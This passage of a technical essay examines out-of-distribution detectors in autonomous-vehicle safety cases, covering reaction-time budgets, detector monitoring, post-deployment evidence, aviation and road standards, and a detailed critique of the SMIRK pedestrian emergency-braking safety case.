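| Total | 4.13 s | 49.3 m |

The car stops 0.7 metres before the crossing. Braking alone takes 33.3 metres, so the earlier steps together can take at most 0.83 seconds. SafeML's 15-image buffer for traffic signs takes 1.5 seconds to fill, so it would be too slow. Handing over to a driver who takes five seconds to respond would use up 100 metres.

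A slippery surface can also prevent the car from stopping in time. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², braking alone takes the whole 50 metres. It would have to approach at no more than about 61 km/h to leave time for the other steps. Slowing down before crossings may therefore improve safety more than a faster detector would.

The budget also shows which cases the claim has to exclude. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead, this car can't stop in time even with an instant alarm, so the claim must state how far away the object is when it comes into view. Fog is different because the car can slow down as soon as it detects the fog, before anyone is near the road.

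The rule for confirming an alarm affects missed detections and false alarms as well as the delay. If the detector flags an unfamiliar object in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, it has only a 73% chance of flagging all of the first three. Requiring only two flags out of three raises this to 97%. But with a 5% false-alarm rate per frame, the chance that three ordinary frames trigger the brakes rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%. Real frames are not independent, so the developers have to measure both probabilities on video.

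Every step needs a worst-case time, measured while the computer is also doing its other work. Hawkins and colleagues require the same of a vehicle's control loop in every test scenario. They also warn that sensor data sent over an external network may arrive too slowly.

### Who checks the detector?

A learned detector has its own requirements, training data and errors, so the six stages apply to it as well. Its developers have to justify its training set and threshold, and independent testers have to verify it on the car's hardware. The detector also adds a hazard, because a false alarm can make the car brake in front of a lorry.

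If every learned component needs a learned detector, the detector needs one too, and so on without end. Some of its failures are simple enough for ordinary software to catch:

- A timer can trigger the fallback if no score arrives within 0.1 seconds.
- A range check can reject impossible scores.
- A self-test can feed the detector a stored foggy image at regular intervals and check that it raises an alarm.
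- A light sensor can enforce the limit on darkness whatever the detector's score.

Engineers can test these checks exhaustively or analyse them by hand, so the checks don't need monitors of their own. However, the checks cannot catch the detector wrongly accepting a new kind of vehicle, because a working detector that makes this mistake still delivers an ordinary score on time and passes its self-test.

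A simpler fallback controller also helps only if its own perception of the road is accurate. The safety argument for missed objects has to end with a measured miss rate and a decision by the people responsible that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The other way to limit the problem is to rely less on the detector. Suppose unfamiliar inputs would cause ten dangerous failures in a million hours and the target is one. A detector alone has to prevent nine of the ten. If an emergency brake based on radar prevents eight, the detector has to prevent only one of the remaining two. Showing that the detector catches 90% of cases takes at least 29 independent tests without a miss, while showing that it catches 50% takes five. But the tests have to use cases that the radar missed, and those may be the hardest ones.

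### Credit for unknown threats

The hardest question about an out-of-distribution detector's role is whether safety engineers should give it credit, that is, relax another requirement because of it.

The argument for giving the detector credit is that it addresses a risk that testing the network can't remove. If a detector demonstrably catches 90% of lens faults, it would be strange to assess the car as if it caught none. Doing so would also give developers less reason to fit one. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues say that redundancy from components that are not machine-learned may reduce the assurance burden on the learned component. This supports the general principle, but it applies more directly to a radar or a light sensor than to a second neural network.

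The argument against giving the detector credit is that nobody can measure its detection rate on threats that nobody has thought of. Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn the task for every possible distribution, so success on known threats doesn't guarantee success on others. Credit can also make the car less safe. If the developers accept a weaker pedestrian network because of the detector, every input that the detector misses goes to that weaker network. If the detector is only an added defence, a miss leaves the car no less safe than it would be without the detector.

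Testers can get some evidence of how well a detector handles unforeseen threats by withholding whole kinds of threat from the developers. Suppose they withhold ten kinds, including smoke, horses and a cracked lens, and the detector reliably catches all ten. If future threats were random draws from the same population, the testers could claim with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 74% of kinds. But the testers chose threats they could imagine, and the ones nobody imagined may be harder to detect.

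It therefore seems justified for the safety case to take credit for the detector against named threats, up to the detection rate that the tests support for cases in which the network fails. For unknown threats, the detector is better treated as an added defence. The safety case can still make claims about how the organisation will respond to unknown threats, such as that it will review every unexplained alarm within a day and can restrict the fleet within an hour. An assessor can check these claims by running a drill.

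### After deployment

Hodge and colleagues say a system must log any evidence that would invalidate its safety case. They also expect an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the problem.

The alarm log provides useful evidence about false alarms, because people can review whether each alarm was justified. It contains no missed detections. To estimate those, someone has to label a random sample of the frames that raised no alarm. If one in 10,000 of these frames contains a missed threat, reviewers will have to label about 10,000 to find one. Reviewing frames with hard braking or disagreements between sensors finds misses faster, but it doesn't give their rate, because those frames aren't a random sample.

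Changes in the alarm rate are also easy to misread. If a car normally raises two alarms per 1,000 km, the chance of six or more in that distance is about 1.7%, assuming alarms are independent. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, about 17 would have six or more by chance. A rise across all the cars in one town is better evidence of a real change, such as a new kind of delivery bike.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and articles on monitoring. It explains that correct labels are often unavailable in operation, so engineers use drift, a change in the distribution of inputs or predictions, as a proxy for lost accuracy. Like an out-of-distribution alarm, drift can occur without errors and can be absent when errors occur.

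Adding the images that caused a justified alarm to the training data can make the system less safe. Suppose a network misses 60 of every 100 riders on a new kind of scooter, and the detector flags 90% of those misses. Six riders are then missed without an alarm. The developers retrain both the network and the detector on scooter images. The network now misses only 30 riders, but the detector has learned to accept scooters and flags just 10% of the misses, so the number of riders missed without an alarm rises to 27.

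It is safer to retrain and test the network before letting the detector treat the new images as normal. The developers then have to test the network and detector together, because their errors may now overlap differently. AMLAS applies its deployment stage to the first release and every later update.

Changing the ODD is often quicker than retraining. If the car fails in low winter sun, the operator can exclude the affected hours at once and restore them when new evidence supports it. Every claim that cites the ODD as context then needs rechecking, including those about fallbacks and sample sizes. This is easier in a dynamic safety case, which links claims to operational measurements so that new data show which claims have become doubtful.

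### Evidence by situation

A single failure rate for the whole ODD can hide the conditions in which a component fails. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead divides the ODD into eight situations, using two values each for rain, wind and time of day. For each situation, a contract states how likely the component is to behave safely and how uncertain that estimate is. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in the vehicle without controlling it.

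The estimates use subjective logic, a calculus that keeps uncertainty separate from belief. If r of n trials succeeded, the belief b in safe behaviour and the uncertainty u are:

b = r / (n + W) and u = W / (n + W)

W is the weight of the prior and is usually 2 when there are two outcomes. The expected success rate is b + a·u, where a is the success rate assumed before any trials.

Suppose a component succeeded in 980 of 1,000 trials on clear days and 8 of 10 on rainy nights, with a = 0.5. The expected success rate is 97.9% on clear days, with an uncertainty of 0.002, and 75% on rainy nights, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Pooling all the trials gives 97.7%, which hides the lower rate on rainy nights. If the car will spend 10% of its time in rainy nights and the rest in clear days, the weighted rate is 95.6%.

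The vehicle's situation may be uncertain. If the vehicle assigns a 70% probability to rain and 30% to dry weather, CUBICS counts a success as 0.7 of a successful trial in the rainy situation and 0.3 in the dry one. Herd and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on an object detector trained on driving images. They report that the separate estimates exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single global estimate had hidden.

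The same bookkeeping would suit an out-of-distribution detector, whose miss rate also varies with conditions, but it has two weaknesses. First, CUBICS assumes that the trials within a situation are exchangeable, so counting video frames as trials would greatly overstate the evidence. Counting 300 frames from one fog bank as separate trials reduces the uncertainty in the formula to 0.7%, whereas counting the fog bank as one trial leaves it at 67%. Second, the situations cover only conditions that someone has listed. A horse on the road on a clear day falls under "clear day", where there are so many ordinary successes that one failure barely changes the estimate.

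Herd and colleagues leave combining contracts from several components to future work. A safety case for a network, its detector and the fallback would need either those combined contracts or joint tests of all three.

### Standards and guidance

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see through fog. It applies to monitoring in the field as well as development. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles and includes safety measures during operation. UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products. Developers who follow it define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show during operation that a claim in the safety case is false. A good indicator would be the number of unfamiliar road users that reviewers find in frames where the detector raised no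 alarm. These documents leave the choice of detector to the developer.

Aviation guidance is more specific about comparing operation with the training data. According to a summary by Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution. An ODD monitor can do the monitoring, but the check requires some form of out-of-distribution detection. In a paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA lists performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking the version in use) as parts of the evidence for an AI system.

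EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules were not yet final in September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

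The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA extended its separate concept paper to reinforcement learning and to what it calls advanced automation, which can include operations with no person present. When no one is present, the system cannot hand over to a pilot as a fallback, so the safety case has to show that the system can reach a safe state by itself.

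## A worked safety case: pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK is an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers, led by the Swedish research institute RISE, applied all six AMLAS stages to its machine-learning component. Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code, data and test results. The component includes an out-of-distribution detector with its own safety requirement, and the published counts are detailed enough to work out the detector's benefits and drawbacks.

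### Two hazards on an empty road

The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straight country road between green fields, on a clear day with clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision. The next steps run only if this is less than four seconds.
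2. YOLOv5s, a small object-detection network, searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles the training data.
4. Hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes with full force.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, but the driver can still brake. It may also brake when nobody is there, which they call ghost braking. They rated this as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver cannot counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper about the project, gives rear-end collisions as the danger of ghost braking.

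Each hazard led to a safety requirement. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds, and it must reject false positives that don't resemble the training data. The autoencoder is there to meet the second requirement. The 2021 paper had described SMIRK's safety mechanism as protection against missed pedestrians, but the finished version protects against ghost braking and makes the system miss pedestrians more often.

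### What the autoencoder checks

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures and five grey shapes. The developers trained the component on a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, and a cylinder. They ran internal tests on another man, another woman, a sphere, and a cone. Engineers who had not worked on the model then verified it on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube, and a pyramid.

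The autoencoder compresses its input to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original size, and raises an alarm if the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of outliers in the validation set.

At first they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. The autoencoder showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a shape on the road changed the total error too little to stand out. They therefore cut out the area around the box YOLOv5s drew and stretched it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The shapes then stood out, but the autoencoder no longer received the rest of the scene.

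The autoencoder is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, because its errors for people and shapes overlapped too much at that range. The developers attribute the overlap to a shortage of close-up training images. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, that object stays rejected. This rule is meant for an ODD with only one object per scene, but a single false alarm about a person 40 metres away also cancels braking when that person is 5 metres away.

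### Fewer false positives, more misses

The table gives the verification results for four of the performance requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5s alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
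| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5s alone exceeded the limit on false positives, with 330 in 158,066 images. About 306 of these were boxes around shapes, and the autoencoder rejected all of them. The rest were boxes that overlapped a real pedestrian too poorly to count as correct, although braking would have been the right response.

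But the autoencoder also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927 in 92,592 images. (One table in the paper prints 2,972, but the other totals imply 2,927.) It therefore discarded about nine correct detections for every shape it rejected.

That ratio and the false-positive result both depend on the test data, in which pedestrians outnumbered everything else by about 26 to 1. YOLOv5s wrongly detected a pedestrian in about 5% of the images that had none, and these pedestrian-free images made up 3.7% of those within 80 metres. If their share had been below about 1.6%, YOLOv5s would have met the limit without any help. On a road lined with posts, it could exceed the limit by much more.

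The last row of the table is the most troubling because the requirement, as written, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%. YOLOv5s alone meets both limits, but with the autoencoder it meets only the 3% limit. The verdict that the component meets all its requirements therefore holds only if 3% is the correct limit.

The misses also came in runs, which are more dangerous than the same number of isolated misses. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3% of the sequences, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if they had been scattered at random.

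### The construction worker

Nearly all the extra misses involved a single figure, the child. The counts below cover all distances, and most of the child's misses were beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply.

| Figure | Misses by YOLOv5s alone | Misses with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The paper reports the first two rows as results for men and women, but the verification data contained only one figure of each. The results are therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder performs worse on men in general. Two of its three training figures were men, and in the internal tests, misses of another man rose only from 99 to 109. The worker's clothes are a more likely cause, since none of the training figures wore work clothes.

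If so, the autoencoder correctly raised an out-of-distribution alarm, because the worker looked unlike the training data. But the alarm was still the wrong result for a system that has to brake for him.

The 7% limit on misses hides this problem because it applies to the average over all figures. Within 50 metres, SMIRK's component missed the worker in about 8.5% of his images. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and the component missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. But it missed 16% of people at the edge of the image, who were entering or leaving the camera's view, and the autoencoder raised that to 22%.

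In the internal tests, the autoencoder raised the number of misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193, in 61,845 images. The problem became clear only when the independent testers used a pedestrian figure, the worker, that the developers had kept out of both training and internal testing. Adding the worker to the training data would probably help with him, but not with the next person in unusual clothes.

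### What an alarm should do

SMIRK brakes only if YOLOv5s detects a pedestrian and the autoencoder does not flag the input as out-of-distribution. If the autoencoder wrongly flags a real pedestrian, SMIRK therefore fails to brake for that person. In a car that slows down when an input is flagged, the same error would only cause a needless delay.

One can reasonably defend SMIRK's design because the system assists a driver who remains responsible for braking. If it does nothing, a driver who hasn't come to rely on it is no worse off than without it, whereas ghost braking adds a new danger.

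This argument is persuasive for a busy road but much weaker in SMIRK's own ODD, which excludes other traffic, so no other vehicle could hit the car from behind. It would fail in a driverless car, where there is no driver to brake if the system doesn't.

A gentler response to the alarm would reduce the conflict between the two hazards. Suppose that YOLOv5s reports a pedestrian, the autoencoder raises an alarm, and the car warns the driver and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The table compares this with the alternatives for a car at 45 km/h, assuming full braking of 6 m/s², a stationary pedestrian and no delay.

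| Response to the alarm | Person 50 m ahead | Person 20 m ahead | Shape on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic braking, as in SMIRK | Collision at 45 km/h unless the driver brakes | Collision at 45 km/h unless the driver brakes | No effect |
| Gentle braking | Stops after 31 m | Collision at about 27 km/h | Slows down needlessly |
| Full braking | Stops after 13 m | Stops after 13 m | Ghost braking |

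Gentle braking prevents the first collision and makes the second less severe. It also gives a driver behind more time to react than full braking does. The developers would still have to treat it as a new hazard and test whether following drivers can cope with it.

The verification data support some caution after an alarm. Of the objects within 80 metres that YOLOv5s classified as pedestrians and the autoencoder rejected, about 90% were people. The share was this high partly because the data contained few shapes. But if there were as many images of shapes as of pedestrians, and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the alarms would still concern people, which is too many to ignore.

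Changing the response would not help people whom YOLOv5s misses, because the autoencoder never checks them. To protect them, the car could slow down whenever the radar reports an imminent collision with something the camera system can't identify, even if YOLOv5s has not drawn a box. This would cause more needless slowing.

### From simulated shapes to real roads

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. They then repeated them all with small random changes. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked as soon as the time to collision reached the limit, and it never braked for a shape.

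Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started so close to the car. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before the impact.

The construction worker appeared in four of the scenarios, or eight runs including repeats, and all were successful. This is weak reassurance, because if SMIRK failed in one of every twelve such encounters, eight runs would still all succeed about half the time.

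The evidence on unfamiliar objects is also thin. The roughly 306 rejected images of shapes come from at most 40 simulated crossings, half with a cube and half with a pyramid. Even if the crossings were independent, 40 successes would be compatible with a miss rate of about 7%. Borg and colleagues give animals as an example of what might cause ghost braking, but they tested only simple grey solids, so the results are little evidence of how the autoencoder would respond to a deer.

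They acknowledge that the simulator limits the value of these examples, because almost nothing varied between scenes except the clouds. They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes another, simpler one, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

The pedestrian component took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and a maximum of 51.6, well within the 100 milliseconds available at ten images a second. These times come from the simulation and may not hold on a vehicle's embedded hardware, which both networks would use heavily, as Yuhas and Easwaran note in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*.

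Borg and colleagues claim only that the safety case's evidence is sufficient within the ODD, and the construction worker and the 1% limit are reasons to doubt even that. AI Sweden, which hosts the data, overstates the claim on its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, where it describes the safety case as proof that the component has achieved its safety goals. RISE states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles' electronics.

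The case establishes that developers can trace a detector from a hazard through a requirement and a numerical limit to a test result. Because it includes the counts for each group, an outsider can also find the problem with the construction worker by simple arithmetic. Readers could not have found it if the case had given only the four percentages for the component with its autoencoder.

### More than one pedestrian

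In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) extended SMIRK's data to busier scenes with MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 simulated sequences in which several pedestrians cross the road alone or in groups. Their method converts the pedestrians' movements in a video into a pattern like a bar code and finds the most similar patterns among those of the 104 sequences. They suggest that a robotaxi could also use it for out-of-distribution detection. Unlike SMIRK's autoencoder, which responds only to unfamiliar appearance, such a detector could respond to unfamiliar movements.

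Using SMIRK in such scenes would require changes to the safety case as well as new training data. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected works only when there is one object. With several, the software would have to track which one it had rejected. Otherwise, rejecting a post could cancel braking for a person walking past it.
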